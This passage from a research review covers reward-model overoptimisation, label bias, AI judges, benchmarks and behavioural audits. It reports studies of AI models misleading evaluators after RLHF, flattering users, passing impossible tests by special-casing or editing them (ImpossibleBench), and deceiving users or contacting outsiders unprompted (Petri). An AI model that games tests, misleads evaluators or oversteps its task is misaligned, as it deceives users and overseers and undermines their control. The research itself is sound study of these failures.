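where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, *K* is the KL divergence the policy may use up, *M* is the number of labels, and *p* is the share of all labelled answers that would suit a given prompt. The best of *m* random draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log *m*) above the average, and *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers. The bound therefore says that a policy can do no better than picking the best suitable answer among those that someone has compared.

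Because of the logarithm, each extra label raises the limit by less than the one before. Going from 20,000 labels to 200,000 raises it by about 10% if *p* = 1, and by about 18% if *p* = 0.01. Ten times as many labels also justify at most about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-*n* sampling means choosing from ten times as many answers.

To test the rule, the team had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then measured the peak gold reward for proxies of up to four billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, log *M* 99.0%, √*M* 80.3% and *M* 57.1%. The slow growth is therefore well established, but its exact form is less certain. Randomly reversing a third of the labels produced a similar trend. These tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The theory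 also assumes that the pairs are chosen without information about the rewards, so it does not cover active selection.

Collecting more labels can help, and so can labeling new answers during training. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that retraining the proxy on new answers *k* times would raise the final gold reward by β*d* log *k*. The second round would add 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*.

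Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, with a simulated annotator labelling answers to 1,000 prompts in each. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most methods the gains slowed after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every design tested. Training the proxy reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest ones, so part of the improvement probably came from having 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round was also safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

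### When the more accurate reward model trains the worse policy

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with the results of PPO training. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more than the score. The policy did much worse when the reward model had started from a different base model or had been trained on different kinds of prompts, even with some of the top-scoring reward models.

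Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where the less accurate reward model trained the better policy. They trained language models to judge which of two short stories was better, with some giving only a verdict and others writing out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on held-out pairs at every size tested. But in online DPO, labels from the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same gold model.

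When the judges and policies each had four billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a peak rating of 961 on a scale fitted to pairwise comparisons. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. Earlier versions of the reasoning judge sometimes produced better policies than later, more accurate versions did.

The two kinds of judge also learned by different training methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with another model as the reference was inconclusive. Evidence for a label-selection method should include a better trained policy. Many of the savings described in earlier sections rest on preference accuracy, which may improve without improving the policy.

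### Sending conflicts between proxy and policy for feedback

Selecting uncertain pairs misses mistakes that a reward model makes with confidence. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for disagreement between the reward model and the policy. If the reward model gives a high score to an answer that the policy rarely writes, training will push the policy towards that answer, so it is worth checking first whether the answer is good.

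The method samples several answers to a prompt and calculates a proxy-policy alignment conflict score (PACS) for each:

$$\mathrm{PACS}(x,y) = \left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

The first fraction is how many standard deviations the answer's proxy reward is above the average for that prompt. The second is the same measure for the log-probability that the policy gives the answer. An answer with a reward two standard deviations above average and a log-probability one standard deviation below has a PACS of 3.

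A second measure, based on Kendall's tau, compares how the proxy and the policy rank all *N* answers to the prompt:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

*C* is the number of pairs of answers that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four answers form six pairs, so rankings that agree on four pairs and disagree on two give 0.33.

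The algorithm picks prompts with a low τ and an average PACS above a threshold, and sends all the answers to them for feedback. The proxy trains on this feedback, and the policy then trains against the improved proxy.

In the safety experiment, the policy had learned about 7 of 19 categories of harm and the proxy about 8, with one category in common. The proxy gave one of its high scores to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, because neither model had seen examples of environmental damage. A second experiment trained for helpfulness on Anthropic's data. The team compared the method with feedback on the same number of randomly chosen answers:

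| Feedback used to improve the proxy | Safety: gold score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness: gold score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random, matched to the loosest threshold | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| Conflicts, loosest threshold | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| Random, matched to the strictest threshold | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Conflicts, strictest threshold | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Selecting conflicts beat random choice in every comparison. No people gave feedback, although the method's name includes "human-in-the-loop". In the results above, existing reward models gave the feedback and also produced the gold scores. The pattern was the same when GPT-4o gave the feedback.

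The strictest threshold selected the fewest answers and gave the best results, which Liu, Khajavi and colleagues credit to better targeting. But the random baseline also improved as its number of labels fell, which targeting cannot explain. Differences between training runs may account for some of this improvement. PACS may also partly measure length, since adding words to an answer lowers its log-probability.

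The method treats agreement between the proxy and the policy as safe, so it would miss an error that both share.

### Errors from too few labels and errors in the labels

The proxy's total error has two parts:

$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - r_{\text{label}}) + (r_{\text{label}} - r^*)$$

Here *r̂* is the proxy reward, *r*\* is what people want, and *r*_label is the reward that unlimited labels of the same kind would produce. The first bracket is error from having too few labels or too small a model. The second is error in the labels themselves, such as annotators' tendency to miss the Friday note. In experiments with a gold model, the second bracket is zero by design because the gold model's labels define the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

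Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect of errors in the labels. They compared what people approved with what was right, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

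For the story questions, the team trained policies against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

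| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed after RLHF. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. They spent at least as long on the answers as before, so they had not become careless. The trained story model cited invented evidence that sounded more convincing and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could still pass every test the evaluators thought of. When the team trained on actual correctness, accuracy rose and the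 models misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious doubts about the experiment, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code truncated the stories, leaving too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models did not see the story at all. A policy trained this way can learn to sound convincing but cannot learn to answer correctly. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

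With full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, RLHF using the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In another run with shortened stories but the same other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text mattered most. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose in that run, so the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

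Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They report that the original team considered the limited information a deliberate part of the design. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence of what happens when the reward cannot detect mistakes, but not of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The evidence is more mixed for programming, because the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and nobody has repeated it with complete ones.

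Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. *RLHS* (2025) attributes the problem to the timing of feedback. An evaluator who rates an answer immediately has to guess how useful it will turn out to be, and a policy can exploit that guess. For example, the tenant might give her shortened email a high rating on Monday, then change her mind on Friday when the plumber finds nobody home. When evaluators gave feedback after a simulation of the consequences, the trained models were more useful.

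### How much bias human labels contain

A widely suspected error in human labels is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Lambert links it to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as seen in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this preference in three datasets of human labels. A language model rated how strongly each answer agreed with or challenged the user's claims. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

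| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user was right. However, Chatbot Arena's 23.4-point preference for agreeing with moral claims that deserved a challenge is worrying. Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values, slightly preferred disagreement on such claims. The size of the bias therefore depends on whom a developer asks and how, and an average over the whole dataset can hide it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even appropriate agreement could teach a reward model to reward agreement in general.

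*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how users reacted to versions of one model that differed in their instructions rather than in RLHF training. The version told to put accuracy first was 81.9% accurate on a test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. Nearly 400 people each discussed policy questions or revised emails with one version, and those who used the accuracy-first version rated it as less respectful and less satisfying. Versions that flattered users scored no higher than the ordinary model. Using these ratings as labels would discourage disagreement more clearly than it would reward flattery.

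### What better-chosen labels leave in place

Selection can reduce errors from having too few labels, but it may not reduce errors in the labels themselves. Suppose that a shortage of labels contributes 0.09 to a reward model's average squared error and bias in the labels contributes 0.04. If the two are unrelated and the first is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a selection method that makes each label as useful as ten would reduce the total from 0.13 to 0.049. A further tenfold improvement would reduce it only to 0.041.

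Efficient selection could make the bias matter more. A developer with a more precise reward model can train the policy further before its measured quality falls, and should do so under the rule from Aouad and colleagues, which assumes unbiased labels. If annotators tend to prefer agreeable answers, the extra training also makes the policy's answers more agreeable.

To correct errors in the labels, annotators need better working conditions, such as the fact-checking tools used for Skywork-Reward-V2. Selecting which examples to label could help fund these improvements, since a developer who halves the number of labels can spend twice as much time on each one.

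## How well common measures capture what users intended

Paying more for each label is worthwhile only if the trained model follows users' intent more closely. Researchers usually judge this by human ratings, AI judges, reward-model benchmarks or automatic checks, all of which measure something easier to observe than the intent itself.

### What InstructGPT's labellers judged

Ouyang and colleagues set out to train a model that acts as its users intend. They divided users' intentions into explicit ones, such as following the instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or harmful content. Labellers compared answers, rated their overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether an answer satisfied a constraint in the instruction.

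Under the written guidance, labellers were to favour answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly. They were also to mark down invented context, such as a polite email reply claiming that the user is busy now but free next weekend. The published guidance has a rule against adding details to a summary but none about leaving details out, so a labeller judging the tenant's shortened email would have to rely on the general aim of helping the user with their task.

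Most of the implicit intentions on this list apply to every user. For example, a labeller can recognise toxic language without knowing who asked for the text. But the tenant's wish to keep the note about Friday depends on her circumstances, and a labeller can only infer it from the email. Labellers marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts. The team also stopped asking labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because they had to speculate too much about how people would use it.

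Labellers prioritised helpfulness when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same answer could therefore win a comparison in training and lose one in the evaluation.

OpenAI now expects its models to meet standards that InstructGPT's labellers didn't check, including control over side effects. A labeller who reads a single answer can rarely judge side effects, because they often appear only after the model has acted.

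### How many raters an evaluation needs

An evaluation with a fixed budget can use many prompts with one rater each, or fewer prompts with several raters. Pandita, Korn and colleagues studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). Two of them, Korn and Welty, wrote in a later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. The figures in *Forest vs Tree* show that the number needed depends on what the evaluation measures.

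The team built a simulator and fitted it to human ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive posts and tweets about jobs. Each simulated item has a set of probabilities β for its possible ratings, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". Model A draws its ratings from the same probabilities as people do. Model B draws from a distorted version:

$$\beta_B = (1-\varepsilon)\,\beta + \varepsilon\,\nu$$

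where ν is random noise and ε sets how much worse B is. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings that showed A to be better, at the usual 5% significance level.

The models were scored on several measures, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy is how often a model's most common rating for an item matches people's most common rating. Total variation compares the full distribution of ratings, so it distinguishes an item on which people split 60-40 from one on which they split 95-5. The table gives the results for ε = 0.3.

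| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings needed (raters per item) | Total variation: ratings needed (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best. Preference accuracy and win rates are similar to this measure because they also record only which answer was preferred. The budget for an evaluation that reports them should usually go toward more prompts, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues collected one label per comparison.

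More raters help when the evaluation has to measure how divided people are. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a majority of five raters will favour the other answer 32% of the time. The standard error of the measured preference share is 22 percentage points with five raters and 11 with twenty, so five ratings are barely enough to distinguish a contested pair of answers from a clear one.

For total variation, a thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments. Eight can be enough in the simulation because the noise affects every item. But a real flaw, such as dropping an important detail when shortening an email, may affect only a few kinds of request, and eight prompts would probably miss it. The team did not check the simulation against newly collected data, and none of its datasets involve comparing answers to instructions.

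Two papers suggest that the required numbers can be higher still. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the habits each rater brings to the many items they rate. With one error measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments. The adjustment matters for projects like Anthropic's, where about 20 crowdworkers produced most of the labels.

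Extra raters, like extra labels, do not help if most readers overlook the missing note about Friday.

### AI judges and their own families

The AI judges used to compute win rates can have severe position bias, which Lee and colleagues corrected for by running each pair in both orders. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Its judges came from four families of older open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Averaging the two orders cancels a pure position bias, but it also turns every pair whose winner changed into a tie, losing any real preference the judge had.

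A preference for answers from the judge's own family is harder to detect, because those answers may simply be better. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support and other families' answers 46% on average. That looks like a bias of 16 points, but the other three judges also gave Qwen's answers 54%. Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

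Here *P*(*j*, *f*) is the average support that judge *j* gives to answers from family *f*. Qwen's lift is 7.6 points. Yi's lift is also 7.6 points, although the simpler comparison shows no bias because Yi's judge gave its own family's weak answers only average support. The lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. The average lift, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten list from the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard.

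Familiarity may partly explain this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, as text from other families. Adding this predictability to the statistical model shrank the effect of family by 61%. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that predictability causes the preference.

Recent models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote which. The team measured bias by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2 places.

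The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured themselves:

| Judge | Bias towards own answer | Share of competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 places | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 places | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 places | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 places | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 places | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually did too. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely won its own contests but still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Revealing the authors' names reduced the bias by only 0.09, so the judges seem to respond to the text more than to the names.

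Many selection experiments avoid most of this problem by comparing a trained policy with its own starting model, or with the same model trained on random labels, so that both sides come from one family. But training can change an answer's length and formatting, and a judge's biases about those will still affect the comparison.

### Length, formatting and agreement with people

Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges prefer longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (at most 0.0103 for any judge). *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used a model to pad answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer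 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer 12 points more often.

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both studies, so the difference comes from the tests. In natural pairs, length varies along with accuracy, detail and relevance, so a correlation can miss a preference that shows up when only length changes. The padded pairs are the better guide to what might happen in policy training, where a policy can learn to pad its answers. But there were only 50 padded pairs, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025.

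In the physicians' test, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. Longer medical answers may also be more complete, and physicians had not finished checking Ansari and colleagues' rankings, so the data cannot show whether longer answers ranked higher because of bias or because they were better.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content formatted with headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges preferred the formatted version by 40 to 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o, the fifth, preferred it by 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. The earlier example of a policy that raises its win rate by adding bullet points is therefore realistic.

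Researchers often defend an AI judge by its raw agreement with people. Norman and colleagues prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept to their usual mix of verdicts but chose at random. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.48. The gap was between 33 and 42 points for every judge.

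Chance agreement explains only part of the gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would still give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest. If so, these judges do well when people have a clear preference but are poor at recognising when people have none.

A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the right verdict depends on objective correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when run twice, yet it favoured the answer in one position in about 62% of comparisons, so consistency across runs is not enough to validate a judge.

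Better judging procedures help some model judges. Soumik had judges reason step by step against written criteria and repeated each comparison with the responses in the opposite order. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but made no significant difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These procedures give the judge no more information about the user, so it still has to guess what the user left out of the prompt, as a human labeller does.

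### Reward-model benchmarks

A reward-model benchmark tests a reward model before anyone trains a policy with it. *RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The final score is the average over the domains. The table shows the results for the highest-scoring model in the paper, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that averaged 84.1%.

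| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the right result | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as written rules require | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the user's request and not a slightly altered one | 98.4% |
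| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers | 81.2% |

The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with only small differences between the correct ones. The domain tests for the arbitrary preferences that Zhang and colleagues found in reward models trained on contested pairs.

The focus domain comes closest to measuring intent. The researchers created its wrong answers by having a language model slightly alter the request and then answer the altered version. The best reward model spotted nearly all of these answers. But the prompt contains the information needed to spot them, and they are wrong for any user who wrote that prompt.

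Benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. The researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from several tests, and the quality of the picks correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. As described earlier, the score predicted the results of PPO training much less well. The researchers advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and adapt it to their own policy, instead of using the model as it is.

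The first RewardBench, an older benchmark, was a worse predictor of results after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those that scored higher on it tended to produce worse results.

### Instructions that a program can check

A short program can check some instructions, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, without a judge. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, adds such requirements to its prompts. Its 2025 successor, IFBench, uses new and harder constraints, and *RewardBench 2* took its constraints for precise instruction following from IFBench. The score is the share of constraints, or of whole prompts, that a model satisfies.

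Program checks take little compute, give repeatable results and aren't affected by persuasive writing. Even the best reward model picked the answer that met the constraint only two-thirds of the time, although a few lines of code could have found it. In the best-of-16 test, benchmark scores also predicted IFEval results less well than they predicted most other results. A developer who wants a policy to follow such constraints may do better to use the program as the reward instead of a reward model.

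Many requests contain no constraints that a program can check. Among the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 26.3% had explicit constraints unrelated to safety, and a program could verify only some of those. More than half of the prompts were for writing, brainstorming and similar open-ended tasks.

A program also checks only the wording. Suppose the tenant asks for an email of fewer than 80 words. The version without the note about Friday passes, and it is easier to keep under the limit than one with the note. Training on this check alone could therefore make the model more likely to drop details she needs. A second check for the word "Friday" would prevent this mistake, but only if someone had already noticed that the word mattered.

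### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how models behave when passing the tests conflicts with following the instructions. It takes programming tasks with automatic tests and changes the tests so that no correct program can pass. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. A model that passes must have broken the specification, perhaps by adding a special rule for 7 or editing the test.

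The "one-off" version changes one expected result, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it. The researchers discarded altered tasks from the larger software projects if the original solution or the unchanged code still passed the tests. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that a model passes, and the ideal rate is zero.

The main instructions told models to put the specification first, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on real software projects and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on shorter, self-contained problems. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so these rates describe the models of 2025.

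The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Zhong and colleagues varied it on conflicting versions of the shorter problems:

| What the prompt told the model | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the specification and pass all tests | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow the specification | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow it, and stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1% | 33% |

All three prompts also banned changes to the tests. The first is a poor test of intent because the user asks for two incompatible things. In the second, the user asks the models only to follow the specification, yet both still usually passed the tests. GPT-5's 1% under the third prompt shows that it could recognise the contradiction and report it, but under the second it did not treat reporting it as part of what the user wanted.

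The difference between the second and third prompts therefore roughly measures how much a model depends on users to state their limits. The prompts produced no significant difference in performance on the original problems, so a developer who looked only at ordinary test scores would have missed this dependence.

When models could flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on normal tasks. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised success on normal tasks from 80% to 83%, averaged over all the models, but also raised cheating from 33% to 38%.

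Language models asked to look for cheating in records of the work caught 86% to 89% of cases on the shorter problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. An AI judge comparing long pieces of work could therefore miss many cases of cheating, and its win rate would not reflect them.

These tasks can be scored exactly because the true requirement is always written down. Most everyday limits are unwritten, so nobody can score whether a model respected the tenant's unstated wishes without first asking her what they were.

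### What the selective-feedback studies measured

The table lists the main studies that chose which language-model answers to label or split the labelling between people and AI. The last column shows whether the source of the labels also scored the result.

| Study | Source of the labels | How the study scored the result | Same source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving, 2022 | Recorded human judgements | Preference accuracy | Yes |
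| Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated annotator | Win rate | Yes |
| Muldrew and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Win rate | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues, 2025 | Existing reward model | Ranking of 500 answers per prompt | Yes |
| ActiveDPO, 2025 | Existing reward model | Average reward | Yes |
| Targeting Misalignment, 2025 | Existing reward models or GPT-4o | Gold reward | Mostly |
| RLTHF, 2025 | GPT-4o and altered human labels | Preference accuracy; win rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Partly |
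| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | People with tools, and AI | Reward-model and chat benchmarks | No |
| Asghari and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated annotator | Win rate | Yes |
| AERO, 2026 | Existing reward model | Win rates from that model and from two GPT-4 models | Partly |
| Oh and colleagues, 2026 | Six AI judges in turn | Win rate; seven standard benchmarks | Partly |
| ActiveUltraFeedback, 2026 | Large language model | AI-judged chat, mathematics, checkable instructions, *RewardBench 2* | No |
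| Ding and colleagues, 2026 | Synthetic preferences for written profiles | Match with those preferences; rankings by 13 people | Partly |

None of these studies scored answers against limits that a user had left unstated. Some covered standards that InstructGPT's team counted as implicit intent, such as harmlessness, but those apply to every user. Ding and colleagues came closest, because their judges rated how well an answer suited a particular person instead of how good it seemed to the judges themselves. But the profiles of these people described tastes, not limits, and the researchers had written them in advance.

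To test directly whether a policy follows users' intent, researchers could ask people to bring real requests and privately record which outcomes they would not accept. They would train one policy on selected labels and another on the same number of randomly chosen labels, then have each person check the answers to their own request. If one policy produced an outcome the person had ruled out in 10% of cases and the other did so in 15%, the study would need about 680 requests per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer judgements than the thousands of labels these methods are meant to save.

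## Behavioural audits and evidence from deployed models

Developers also run behavioural audits, which can test whether a trained model respects limits that users never state. In an audit, people or other AI models put the model in invented situations and look for behaviour that its users or developers would not want. Audits need no preference labels, so a developer who trains on fewer labels could spend some of the savings on auditing. Whether that would protect users depends on what audits can find and how easily the developer can fix the faults.

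### How an audit works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, automates much of the process:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation, the tools available in it and the behaviour to look for.
2. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, while the model under test (the target) responds. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
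3. A judge model reads the transcript, picks out the relevant passages and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
4. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the seed instructions.

An audit could cover the tenant's email. The seed instruction would give the target an email tool and have the auditor ask for a shorter, more polite version. It would also record that the tenant wants to read the email before it is sent, which the auditor would not mention. The judge would check whether the target kept the note about Friday and whether it sent the email without asking. The judge would not have to guess the tenant's unstated preference, because the researcher would have written it down. But somebody has to think of that preference first, and Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

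People also have to check the judge. A typical transcript in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) is about 6,000 words long. Reading 1,000 of these at 250 words a minute would take 400 hours, as long as 12,000 two-minute comparisons of summaries. Reviewers therefore read only a sample.

Reading only the transcripts that the judge flags catches false alarms but not missed faults. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its review tool reported, but cautions that the tool may have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested its automated monitor on cheating that people had already identified, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

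Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged transcripts gives a rough upper limit on how many faulty ones the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts, and reviewers check a random 100 of the other 960 and find no faults. About 3% of the 960, or 29 transcripts, could still be faulty.

An audit's examples of bad behaviour are not enough to remove a fault through training, because reward models learn from comparisons between better and worse answers. Someone would have to write a better response for each flagged situation, and cover enough different situations for the model to learn the general rule. A developer could train on the judge's scores instead, but this risks overoptimisation, and the same judge would then be a poor check on whether the fault was gone.

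### What Petri found and how its judges behaved

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 performed best overall, with roughly equal results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived simulated users at rates the researchers found concerning.

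Some target models also took drastic action without being asked. The auditor gave them a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing by their fictional employer among the files. Several models reported the employer to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was dumping clean water into the ocean, which the files said was safe.

The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models were much more likely to contact outsiders when they worked autonomously towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing. Models that expected to report back to a user usually just told the user what they had found.

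Petri also saves researchers time. Anthropic's team had spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning. Recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes.

The judges were less dependable. When one judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's own models as less misaligned than the other judges did, similar to the family bias found in AI judges of answer quality. Another judge, o4-mini, tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated concerning transcripts.

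Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a model's absolute scores. Many of the seed instructions are not designed to provoke the behaviour being scored, so the average depends on which instructions are used. Comparisons between models on the same instructions are more informative.

### How Bloom measures a known behaviour

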